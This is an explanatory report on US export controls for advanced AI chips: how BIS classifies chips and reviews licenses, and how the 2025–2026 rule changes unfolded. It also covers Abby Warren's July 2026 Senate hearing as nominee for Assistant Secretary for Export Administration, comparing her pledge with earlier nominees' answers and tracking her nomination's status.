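# Trump's export control nominee and her pledge on AI technology

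## What are export controls on AI, and who sets them?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who abroad may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on products with both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. Since October 2022, the controls have covered the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Abby Warren, President Trump's nominee for Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, would run the part of BIS that drafts these rules and reviews applications for export licenses.

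Weapons such as tanks and missiles fall under separate State Department rules, and nobody expects to sell them freely. "Dual-use" goods, such as machine tools, sensors and computers, are harder to regulate because they mostly go to ordinary customers but sometimes end up in a weapons program. AI chips are especially difficult because a data center that runs a shopping assistant one week could use the same hardware to sort satellite photographs for an army the next. Banning every such sale would damage a country's own electronics industry, but allowing them all would help equip its rivals. Governments usually compromise by requiring an export license, which is permission for a particular export to a particular buyer. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a background report for Congress, Fergusson and Kerr (2021) call the balance between security and competitiveness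 "complex and challenging" and say it has been difficult for decades.

### What the controls are for

BIS draws its powers from the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (ECRA). Under the law, the government may restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and harm American security. It may also restrict items when doing so would significantly further U.S. foreign policy. But it may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary.

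Congress also said that controls should preserve American military superiority and serve foreign policy, including human rights. Officials must keep checking whether the controls hurt American leadership in science and manufacturing, which in the words of the statute requires that American firms be "competitive in global markets". Congress noted that controls generally work less well when the United States imposes them alone on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere, and that enforcement takes "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation". Officials may use their powers only to further all these objectives together.

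These objectives can conflict. An official who wants to keep every advanced chip out of China can cite military potential, while a chipmaker can cite competitiveness, and the law supports both arguments. Much of the choice therefore falls to whoever holds office. Congress gave the authority to the president, who must rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to exercise it, under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*. ECRA also exempts BIS from the normal duty to propose a rule and wait for public comment. BIS often issues an "interim final rule" instead, which takes effect without prior comment, so policy can change overnight.

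### Exports, re-exports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States as an export. Emailing a controlled chip design to Munich is an export, just like sending a crate there by plane. The regulations also treat showing the design to a foreign engineer in a Texas office as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

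A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as an American server sent from Singapore to Vietnam. A transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as when a bank in Singapore sells its American server to a drone maker there. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way to China count as an export to China.

An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. A product made abroad generally comes under the EAR if controlled American components or software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. For some sensitive products, any American content is enough.

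Counting components would miss many AI chips, though. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but factories in Taiwan make them. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips based on the tools used to produce them rather than their parts. A chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology. Advanced chip factories rely heavily on American design software and machinery, so few leading AI chips fall outside the rule. As of August 2026, the rule as written applied to chips bound for anywhere in the world. That worldwide scope dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration has said it will not enforce, but BIS had applied the test to chips bound for China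 since 2022.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the purpose.

### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose an American manufacturer has an order for 100 AI servers, with eight chips in each, from a cloud company in Shanghai.

The manufacturer starts by classifying the goods. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and the computers that contain them have entries of their own, which depend on the chip inside. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

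TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the step that neural networks repeat over and over. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length offsets that. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

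A data center chip falls into the strictest category of the entry if its TPP is at least 4,800. If the chips in the Shanghai order perform 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, their TPP is 16,000, more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density is at least 5.92. BIS calculates density by dividing the TPP by the area of the chip's processing circuitry in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets the test if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the 4,800 threshold by wiring together small, dense chips.

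Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Venezuela and others. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes this list from the State Department's embargo notices, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ, according to the bureau's *Country Groups*. Macau is not under an arms embargo, so the chip rules name it separately each time. Selling chips this powerful to Shanghai requires a license.

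The manufacturer also has to know who the buyer is. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organizations. Exports to them need a license, which BIS usually refuses. To add an organization, officials need reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The license requirement applies whether the listed organization is the purchaser, a middleman, the recipient or the final user, and it can cover goods that would otherwise not need a license. The intended use can also trigger a license requirement, for instance if the goods will go into a supercomputer in China.

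Suppose the Shanghai company is not on the list and wants the servers for commercial cloud services. The manufacturer applies electronically. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, it must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the total TPP of each item. For one of these eight-chip servers, that would be 128,000. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the purchase order, so a license for 100 servers would not normally cover a shipment of 1,000.

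*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lays out the timetable from here. BIS has nine days to check the application and either decide it or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its basis in the statute and the regulations. A department that doesn't give a properly reasoned recommendation in time is treated as having no objection.

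If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

| Who decides | How | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | its chair | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| The president | alone | none stated | none |

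Together with the first 39 days, these periods total 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve an application or send it to the president. The wait can be longer because the clock stops when BIS needs more information from the applicant, wants officials to check the buyer abroad, or has to consult another government. The process somewhat favors Commerce, whose view stands unless another department objects in time and keeps appealing. But any department that tries to push a sale through against a determined opponent risks having the dispute go to the president.

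The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a license review policy in advance for each kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse the license unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, there is no presumption either way. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) uses both policies. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second get case-by-case review when exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau, if the applicant meets a list of conditions. Other advanced AI chips for Country Group D:5 face a presumption of denial.

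With a TPP of 16,000 per chip, the order in the example could qualify for case-by-case review. If the same servers shipped from a warehouse in Singapore, the sale would be a re-export and the presumption of denial would apply. The review policy also affects whether companies apply. BIS expected the 2026 change to bring in about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies were more likely to apply when denial was not the likely outcome.

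More than one review policy can apply to a single application. If the Shanghai company were on the Entity List, the application would be subject to the review policy for that company as well as the one for the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* guidance, the application would be denied if either policy required denial.

BIS then decides whether to grant the license. If it intends to deny the license, it sends the applicant its reasons in writing. The applicant has 20 days to respond before the denial and can appeal afterwards. If BIS approves the application, the license covers only the items, uses and parties listed in it. A false statement in the file voids the license from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke a license without notice.

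### How the chip rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls aimed at AI chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7. It cited China's use of advanced chips and supercomputers for AI and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology to the armed forces. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the chip entry and specified which computers and other products containing such chips were controlled. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, applications would have a presumption of approval until a country used up its allocation of chips, while 18 allies and partners got an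 exception and arms-embargoed countries kept the presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On December 8, 2025, as JD Supra recounts, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, and a January 2026 rule put the new policy into the Export Administration Regulations. BIS gave American leadership in AI as the reason for relaxing the controls, having quoted the Export Control Reform Act's passage on American technological leadership when it expanded them in the AI Diffusion Rule.

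### Who runs the bureau

An under secretary heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and, under a U.S. Department of Commerce order, "determines the policy, directs the programs" and is responsible for everything it does. The Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler to the post in March 2025 by 54 votes to 45. He came from the law firm WilmerHale, where he represented American manufacturers in trade cases and advised clients on sanctions and export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*. In Trump's first term he was an assistant secretary of commerce for enforcement and compliance, but that job concerned anti-dumping duties and trade agreements. When the January 2026 rule came out, Kessler said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

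Two assistant secretaries under him run the units that exporters deal with. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement oversees the investigators who pursue illegal exports and unauthorized uses. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, the post for which Trump chose Abby Warren, is responsible for the rules and licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's undated *BIS leadership and offices* page lists Noah Jaffe as the official performing the duties of that post.

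## What did the nominee promise the Senate?

Abby Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on July 23, 2026, that if confirmed, she would carry out the law, work to make export controls "effective and enforceable", and cooperate with Congress, allies and industry. She did not promise to tighten any particular control or to leave the existing ones unchanged.

Export controls were a side subject at the hearing that morning. The Senate Banking Committee's *Nomination Hearing* (2026) notice lists three nominees: Abby Warren, Irving Dennis for chief financial officer of the housing department, and Brian Johnson for director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Democrats focused on Johnson. Berry (2026) wrote in *CFPB pick Johnson eludes Democrats in confirmation hearing* that Democratic opposition dominated the hearing and that Johnson got through it without revealing his specific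 plans for the agency.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also spent most of her opening remarks on Johnson. The Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Warren Delivers Remarks At Hearing Of Trump CFPB Nominee Brian Johnson* (2026), has one sentence about the export control nominee, Abby Warren. The senator said Abby Warren had been at the Commerce Department for over a year while the administration "rolled back export controls on advanced AI chips" and undermined national security.

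### A lawyer from inside the department

Abby Warren's earlier jobs had little to do with export controls. According to her Department of Commerce biography, *Abby Warren*, she studied law at the University of Virginia, clerked for Judge Elizabeth Branch on a federal appeals court and handled commercial lawsuits at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. She also worked for the Senate on the Supreme Court nominations of Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, so she already knew confirmation hearings as a staffer.

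She left the law firm in February 2023, according to the financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Abby Warren*, and became chief counsel for oversight and investigations at the Senate Commerce Committee. In January 2025 the Trump administration picked her as the Commerce Department's Deputy General Counsel for AI and Technology, the job she still held at the hearing. She pointed out to the senators that, with her clerkship, she had worked in all three branches of the federal government. Her disclosure lists no shares in Nvidia or AMD, whose chip exports her office would license, other than any held by her index funds.

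As deputy general counsel, Abby Warren oversees the department's legal and policy issues on AI. She held that post when BIS wrote the January 2026 rule on selling H200 chips to China. She did not mention the rule in her opening statement or say whether she had worked on it. Senator Warren still held the rollback against her. This put the nominee in the awkward position of promising a new policy while having to answer for the existing one.

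### The wording of the pledge

Two days after the hearing, the news agency IANS published a report that mentioned tougher controls in its headline. The report opened with the nominee's pledge to ensure that America's most advanced technologies would not aid the military ambitions of its adversaries.

Her written text, the *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), is more cautious. In it, she describes the purpose of export controls as keeping sensitive technology from contributing to "the military modernization or strategic ambitions of our adversaries". Officials who disagree about nearly every license could accept that description. Her promise comes near the end, in one sentence with three parts.

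She began by promising to "faithfully execute the laws enacted by Congress", which is the least any nominee could promise. The promise rules out ignoring the law's requirements, but exporters and senators can't tell from it which aims of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) she would favor when those aims conflict.

Next, she promised to "work to ensure that BIS's export controls are effective and enforceable". This is the part of her pledge closest to a policy. A control is effective if it keeps the technology from the people it is meant to stop, and enforceable if investigators can detect and prove violations.

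People who draft export rules constantly have to trade off effectiveness against ease of enforcement. A limit on a chip's computing power is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can measure the chip, but a manufacturer can design a new one just under the limit and sell it to the same customer. A ban on any use by a foreign army targets the harm directly, but an inspector in a data center can't easily see whose work the machines are doing. Abby Warren did not say in her statement which current rules she thought were ineffective or hard to enforce.

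An "enforceable" rule may still go unenforced. Abby Warren could write rules that are easier to enforce and advise the other assistant secretary on them, but she did not promise more inspections or prosecutions. She could not have, because the investigators answer to that colleague.

Finally, she promised to "collaborate closely" with Congress, international partners, and people across government and industry. Congress had already noted in ECRA that allied support is valuable. Working with industry is more delicate because it includes the companies that want the licenses, but she said the purpose of the collaboration was to advance national security interests.

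On the day of the hearing, Senator Warren wrote to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who would be the nominee's boss, and invoked a legal power to demand information about BIS's enforcement of the AI chip controls. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she accused the bureau of failing to fix a loophole that it "had every opportunity" to fix. A complete reply would be a more useful sign of collaboration with Congress than anything a nominee can say at a hearing.

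Abby Warren's statement does not mention China, chips or semiconductors, and "AI" appears only in her job title. She spoke instead of "adversaries", "strategic competitors" and "emerging technologies". Her call for an "adaptable" system of rules also leaves her position open, because officials can adapt a rule by loosening it.

One phrase does suggest wider controls. ECRA refers to items that could add to another country's "military potential", but Abby Warren also mentioned adversaries' "strategic ambitions". Those would include a rival's wish to lead the world in commercial AI, even if its military never used the technology. If she applied that standard to licenses, she would refuse many that she could grant under a narrower military test. But the phrase is only two words, and she used it in the description rather than the promise, so it is weak evidence of how she would decide.

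The Republicans who spoke for her talked about China much more openly than she did. Senator Ted Cruz introduced her. He chairs the Commerce Committee, where she used to work. According to IANS, he said the United States was in "a race with China on who will lead in artificial intelligence" and that she would help write export policy so that America could compete.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had a similar message in remarks that appear in the committee's *Chairman Scott* (2026). He called export controls important for keeping sensitive technology from adversaries and ensuring that the United States, not China, wins "the global AI race". He also reminded the nominee that her decisions would affect small businesses, the health of the technology sector and American competitiveness. He said the country had to keep technology from its enemies while continuing "to lead,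 innovate, and compete".

Scott set two aims and did not say which should take priority when they conflict. His metaphor of a race doesn't settle this, because both camps in the chip debate use it. Those who want to withhold chips say that selling them helps China catch up, while those who want to sell say that American companies stay ahead by supplying the world, including China. Kessler defended the H200 decision in similar terms. Abby Warren also paired the two aims in her statement, which spoke of stopping adversaries and "at the same time" helping American companies "remain the global leaders". She thus avoided saying what she would do when she could not do both.

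### Three questions from Democrats

IANS reported three exchanges on export controls, all with Democrats. In each, the senator raised a specific controversy and Abby Warren answered in general terms.

Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada worried that easing restrictions on advanced semiconductors could speed up China's progress in AI. Asked how she would keep such technology from China, Abby Warren said that as an attorney, "I go back to the statute", meaning ECRA. She said the government should impose controls where there are "significant national security concerns", while considering the economic impact of those controls.

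That is a fair short summary of the law, but it is an incomplete answer to Cortez Masto because the statute leaves the weighing to officials. Unlike a judge, who can stop at the statute, an assistant secretary for export administration has to write the rule.

She then said, "My understanding is that there are strong controls in place", but added that technology keeps changing and that she and her staff would be "constantly looking" at whether the controls had kept up. This is the closest she came to the tougher policy in the headline, though it is still not very close. She was defending controls that her department had relaxed six months earlier. It's also unclear whether keeping up would mean tightening the controls or loosening them. Someone who fears China's progress might want the government to restrict new kinds of equipment as they appear, while someone who wants more exports might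 say that last year's best chip is now ordinary and no longer worth guarding.

Jack Reed of Rhode Island asked about reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported advanced Nvidia and AMD chips before the government closed an alleged loophole. The nominee replied that she was "not aware of any such loophole", but promised to review the existing rules and to work with the enforcement side of BIS "to vigorously enforce those rules".

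It would be strange for the Commerce Department's senior AI lawyer not to have heard of this loophole, since the department had already issued guidance to close it. A more charitable reading is that she was using "loophole" as lawyers do, for conduct that the rules fail to forbid. If the rules had always required a license for those sales, the companies that didn't get one broke the law, and the guidance only restated the requirement. She may also have wanted to avoid admitting a loophole in public because that would give a defense to any exporter that BIS later wanted to punish. But she did not explain the distinction in the answer that IANS quoted, so a listener would have thought that she either didn't know about the problem or didn't accept that there had been one.

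Her promise to review the rules was still the most concrete thing she offered that day, because it covered a specific subject and senators could later ask her what she had found.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked about the administration's decision to ease some export restrictions for the United Arab Emirates. He cited reports that career officials had raised concerns about possible links between China and G42, an Emirati technology company. Abby Warren said she was "not aware of any specific concerns". She said she valued the expertise of the bureau's career staff and would work closely with them.

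The concerns were already public. Senator Warren had attacked the decision on July 10, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). According to a letter on the committee's website, Politico reported on July 22, the day before the hearing, that staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House had gone ahead anyway. Abby Warren may not have seen the internal warnings, because she worked in the general counsel's office and not in BIS. Officials also have reasons not to discuss internal advice in public. But she could have said that she couldn't discuss it, and instead she said that she didn't know of it. That left Van Hollen with no answer on whether such warnings should have changed the decision.

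Her warm words about career staff are not a commitment either. Van Hollen complained that political leaders had heard the experts and overruled them, and an official who works closely with experts can still overrule them.

### How Heid and Peters answered

Nominees are usually cautious at these hearings because they haven't started the job, can't bind the president, and could cause trouble in a later case by making a careless promise about a particular company. Two other Trump nominees for senior BIS posts went before the same committee in 2025, and their answers help distinguish Abby Warren's caution from the usual kind.

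Landon Heid was nominated for the post Abby Warren now seeks, but his nomination was withdrawn. David Peters was nominated for Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. Senator Warren sent both men long lists of written questions, and their replies appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025) and *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025). The comparison isn't quite even, since Abby Warren gave the three answers above aloud and had no time to polish them. If anything, though, one would expect written answers to be more guarded.

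Nominees routinely fall back on the statute. Peters did so repeatedly. Asked to put any company that smuggles goods to Russia's war effort on the Entity List, he committed only to "following the law and applicable regulations". When Senator Warren asked Kessler how he would balance national security against the cost to industry, he cited ECRA's statement of policy and wrote that controls should be "tailored" and not "unnecessarily broad", in answers that the Senate Banking Committee published. Abby Warren's reply to Cortez Masto was therefore standard, as was her enthusiasm for vigorous enforcement. Peters had promised "vigorous and fair enforcement", and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Eyes Rigorous Enforcement of Export Controls* (2025) reports that at his own hearing he wanted BIS to investigate and prosecute violators "aggressively".

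Even Heid, the bluntest of them, hedged on questions about the president's choices. Asked when it would be right to relax controls on Russia, he wrote that BIS should follow the president's foreign policy. He would not commit to putting the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT on the Entity List, and said only that firms like it deserved "intense scrutiny". Senator Warren asked him and Peters to promise that for four years after leaving they would not take money from companies BIS regulates. Both said they would follow the applicable ethics rules.

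But Heid did say what he thought was wrong. His opening statement is the best comparison with Abby Warren's because both were prepared texts for the same job. Heid (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid*, called China's pursuit of AI, advanced semiconductors and other technologies "a profound threat" and named the Chinese Communist Party, Xi Jinping and Huawei. He also indicated roughly how hard he meant to try to stop China, saying he wanted to work with allies so that it would be "fully denied critical goods necessary to its technological ambitions".

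Heid was as direct in his other answers. He wrote that the United States had been "too slow" to respond to changing technology and to adversaries' attempts to obtain it, and that it should update its controls often. Abby Warren, by contrast, thought strong controls were in place. Heid also said he would work to keep China from reaching advanced American AI technology "either through direct imports or remotely", which covered renting computing power as well as shipping chips. At his hearing, he suggested a 50 percent ownership rule for the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). BIS issued a rule of that kind, the Affiliates Rule, five months later.

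Peters was far vaguer than Heid, but he wrote "Yes" when asked whether Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had broken American law by producing advanced chips with American technology. None of the answers IANS quoted from Abby Warren is that direct.

Part of the difference must come from their careers. Heid had specialized in China. He had spent five years as a diplomat, including a posting in Beijing, and had then worked for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Lawyers learn not to volunteer information, and Abby Warren had worked as a litigator, a Senate investigator and a department lawyer.

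Timing probably explains more of the difference between Heid's and Warren's statements. Heid spoke in April 2025, when a Trump nominee could blame gaps in the rules on past officials' slowness. By July 2026, the administration had decided to allow H200 sales to China and had eased the rules for the Emirates. If Abby Warren had said that China must be "fully denied" the goods it needed for its ambitions, a senator could have asked why her department was preparing to license them.

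Heid was the blunter nominee, but his answers were not a safer guide to policy, since Trump announced the H200 sales eight months after his hearing. Heid's firmness also won him no Democratic support. The committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025), and Senator Warren criticized him for what he had refused to rule out. Warren had also called Peters "woefully unprepared for this role", and he advanced by the same margin that July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). Given these results, a nominee has little to gain from being specific and could easily embarrass the White House.

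The drawback of this caution is clearest on the Gulf states. In June 2025 Senator Warren asked Peters whether the United States needed robust safeguards to stop Saudi Arabia and the Emirates from passing American chips on to China. He gave no clear answer at the hearing, so she asked again in writing and demanded a yes or no. Peters replied that he shared her concern about unlawful re-exports, but that her question was about making rules, which was the job of the "Office of Export Administration". Abby Warren is the nominee to run that side of the bureau. When Van Hollen raised the Emirates with her thirteen months later, she said she was not aware of any specific concerns.

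## What would the job let her decide, and has she been confirmed?

As Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Abby Warren would lead the BIS staff who draft export rules and decide license applications. She would also chair the committee that settles licensing disputes between departments. She would have a lot of influence over the details of AI chip policy, though several people could overrule her. It's unclear whether she has the job yet. As of December 5, 2026, there was no known record of a vote on her nomination in the Senate Banking Committee or the full Senate.

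The assistant secretary leads the technical specialists who control exports of dual-use and some military items, according to *Thea Kendler*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's biography of the lawyer who held the post under President Biden. The assistant secretary's staff also analyze the effects of export controls and support the American defense industry.

The power to draft rules gives an official little say over the biggest decisions but a lot over the details. Whoever drafted the January 2026 rule had no say in whether China could buy the H200, because President Trump had already decided that. But someone still had to settle how powerful a chip could be and still get case-by-case review, whether re-exports would qualify, and what applicants would have to prove. Changing any of those terms would change how many chips reach China, and few people outside the industry would notice.

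An assistant secretary can't read every license application, but she can tell her staff how much evidence to demand about a buyer, or how strong a reason must be to overcome a presumption of denial. Two officials could therefore run very different licensing policies under the same written rule.

The analysis of effects matters because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires officials to weigh a control's economic impact. If Abby Warren gets the job, her staff will produce many of the estimates of that impact. A high estimate of lost chip sales would strengthen the case for loosening a control, while an estimate that China would soon make its own chips anyway could support either side.

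### How a disputed license reaches her

Suppose BIS licensing staff want to approve the Shanghai company's order for 100 AI servers, but the Defense Department recommends denial. The case goes first to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, decides alone. If the chair approves the license, Abby Warren would formally enter the dispute only after a Defense Department appeal.

The appeal goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which the assistant secretary chairs. She would have less power there than the chair of the committee below has on that one, because the Advisory Committee decides by majority vote. If Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all vote, Commerce needs the support of two other departments to win. If the other three vote against a license, it fails even if she supports it.

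The losing side can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board and then to the president. The board also decides by majority vote, so its cabinet members can reverse a decision in the assistant secretary's favor.

Commerce therefore has less control over a license decision at each higher level of appeal, which gives a determined opponent a reason to keep appealing. But each appeal takes up the time of more senior people, and a cabinet secretary is unlikely to dispute a routine shipment. The departments probably settle most disagreements early, often by attaching conditions to the license.

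The same committee can also hear disputes about the Entity List. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on which organizations to list. They can add one by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A department that loses a vote can take the matter to the Advisory Committee. Abby Warren would again have only one vote there, in some of the disputes over Chinese companies.

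Her superiors could overrule her without going through this process. The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, directs the bureau's policy, so he can tell her how Commerce should vote. The president can change the policy for a whole class of licenses, which leaves the committees little to argue about. When the White House eased the controls for the United Arab Emirates, an assistant secretary who shared the career staff's reported worries could have argued their case to her superiors but could not have blocked the decision.

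She would have the most freedom to decide matters on which her superiors have no strong view. Those make up most of the bureau's work, but probably include few sales of advanced AI chips to China or the Gulf.

### Kendler, Heid and the vacancy

Presidents' last two picks for the post before Abby Warren both had long experience with China or export controls. Thea Kendler had spent ten years as a lawyer in the counsel's office of the Bureau of Industry and Security and had then prosecuted national security cases at the Justice Department, according to the bureau. She had also studied Chinese. The Senate confirmed her unanimously on December 14, 2021, the date given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement.

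Kendler had resigned by the time Trump nominated Landon Heid in February 2025 to succeed her. BIS had no confirmed under secretary then either, and Kessler did not take over until March. The bureau apparently paused its work on license applications in February, according to Mondaq's *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS*.

Export Compliance Daily reported that Heid testified on April 10 and that the Banking Committee approved him on May 6, by 13 votes to 11. His nomination then went onto the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of business awaiting a floor vote, as number 116, but got no further. The last entry in Congress.wiki's record of the nomination, *PN25-17*, is a message from the president withdrawing it.

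Trump withdrew Heid's nomination in autumn 2025. Freifeld, who reported the withdrawal for Reuters, called Heid a "China hawk" and wrote that the move raised questions about a softer approach to Beijing. Chris McGuire, a technology and security expert who had left the State Department that summer, called the withdrawal "very concerning" and feared that the administration planned to further weaken restrictions on selling advanced technology to China.

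McGuire had some reason to worry. In July 2025 the administration had reversed its April decision to restrict sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Heid's blunt testimony about China would have made him an awkward choice to oversee licensing of those sales. Trump's announcement later that year about the much stronger H200 fits McGuire's prediction well.

But none of this shows why Trump dropped Heid. Neither the White House nor Heid responded to Freifeld's request for comment. Heid was working for the National Security Council at the time, so the administration had not shut him out of security policy altogether. BIS also adopted one of his tougher ideas that autumn, the 50 percent ownership rule for the Entity List, although it suspended the rule in November. The withdrawal is better read as one of several signs of a softer line, and the chip sales are much stronger evidence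 of it.

The Senate did fill the other assistant secretary's post, confirming David Peters for export enforcement in the same week as the department's general counsel, according to Manufacturing Dive. Democrats on the committee had opposed Peters as solidly as Heid, so their opposition can't explain why only Peters was confirmed.

Without a confirmed assistant secretary, stand-ins such as Noah Jaffe have done the work. BIS describes him as "performing the duties" of the post, not as "acting assistant secretary". The Vacancies Act limits how long someone may fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post in an acting role, and agencies often use "performing the duties" for an official who does the work without the title.

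A stand-in can run the office, sign routine documents and supervise staff, but probably has less influence in a dispute with another department because officials there know the stand-in could be gone next month. The president can also leave a stand-in in place for a long time without the Senate ever questioning that person in public. By Abby Warren's hearing, the post had lacked a confirmed holder for at least 17 months.

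### Where the nomination stands

The White House's *Nominations and Withdrawals Sent to the Senate* lists "Abby Warren, of Virginia, to be an Assistant Secretary of Commerce." The list is undated, but it also includes the withdrawal of a nomination that the Senate received on February 11, 2026, so Trump must have nominated her between then and her hearing on July 23.

After a hearing, the committee has to vote on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. On September 17, the Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 to advance Brian Johnson, who had testified alongside Abby Warren, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Committees often vote on nominees from the same hearing together, so it would have been natural to vote on Warren at that meeting too. The Reuters report covers only Johnson, but a news agency could easily leave out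 a less prominent nominee, so it is unclear from the report whether the committee voted on her.

The committee was still handling nominations on December 1, when it approved two nominees for the Securities and Exchange Commission by 24 votes to 0, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). The Johnson in that headline is Kristin Johnson, not Brian.

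If the committee has approved Abby Warren, the Senate could confirm her as part of a large group. It used to need unanimous consent to consider several nominees at once. Under a procedure adopted in 2025, a simple majority can end debate on a group of nominees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). These groups can include assistant secretaries but not judges.

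To confirm nominees in a batch, senators first adopt a resolution naming them, then limit debate on the nominees, and finally vote on all of them together. A U.S. Senate order from August 2026 shows one batch near the end of this process. Abby Warren would have needed a committee vote within days of her hearing to be in it.

The next known opportunity for her confirmation is the batch of nominees that Senate Majority Leader John Thune introduced on December 1. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on the resolution for that batch, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). Republicans cast all the votes in favor, and Democrats and independents cast all the votes against. The vote was procedural and confirmed no one. The Yeas & Nays page doesn't list the nominees, so it doesn't show whether she is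 among them.

Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump’s Diplomatic Nominees* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that a single Republican senator can keep a nominee out of a batch by objecting, and that party members excluded three nominees for ambassador this way. Senators Tim Scott and Ted Cruz supported Abby Warren at her hearing, which helps, but a colleague's objection or the lack of a committee vote could still keep her out.

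Semafor called the December batch the "final package". A nominee outside it would need a separate vote, or every senator's agreement, in the few weeks before the current Congress ends in early January. Floor time is scarce. *Senate Republicans Race to Confirm 100 Trump Nominees* (Chastain, 2026) reports that Thune wants to confirm about 100 nominees by the end of the year, and many of them are judges who need votes of their own.

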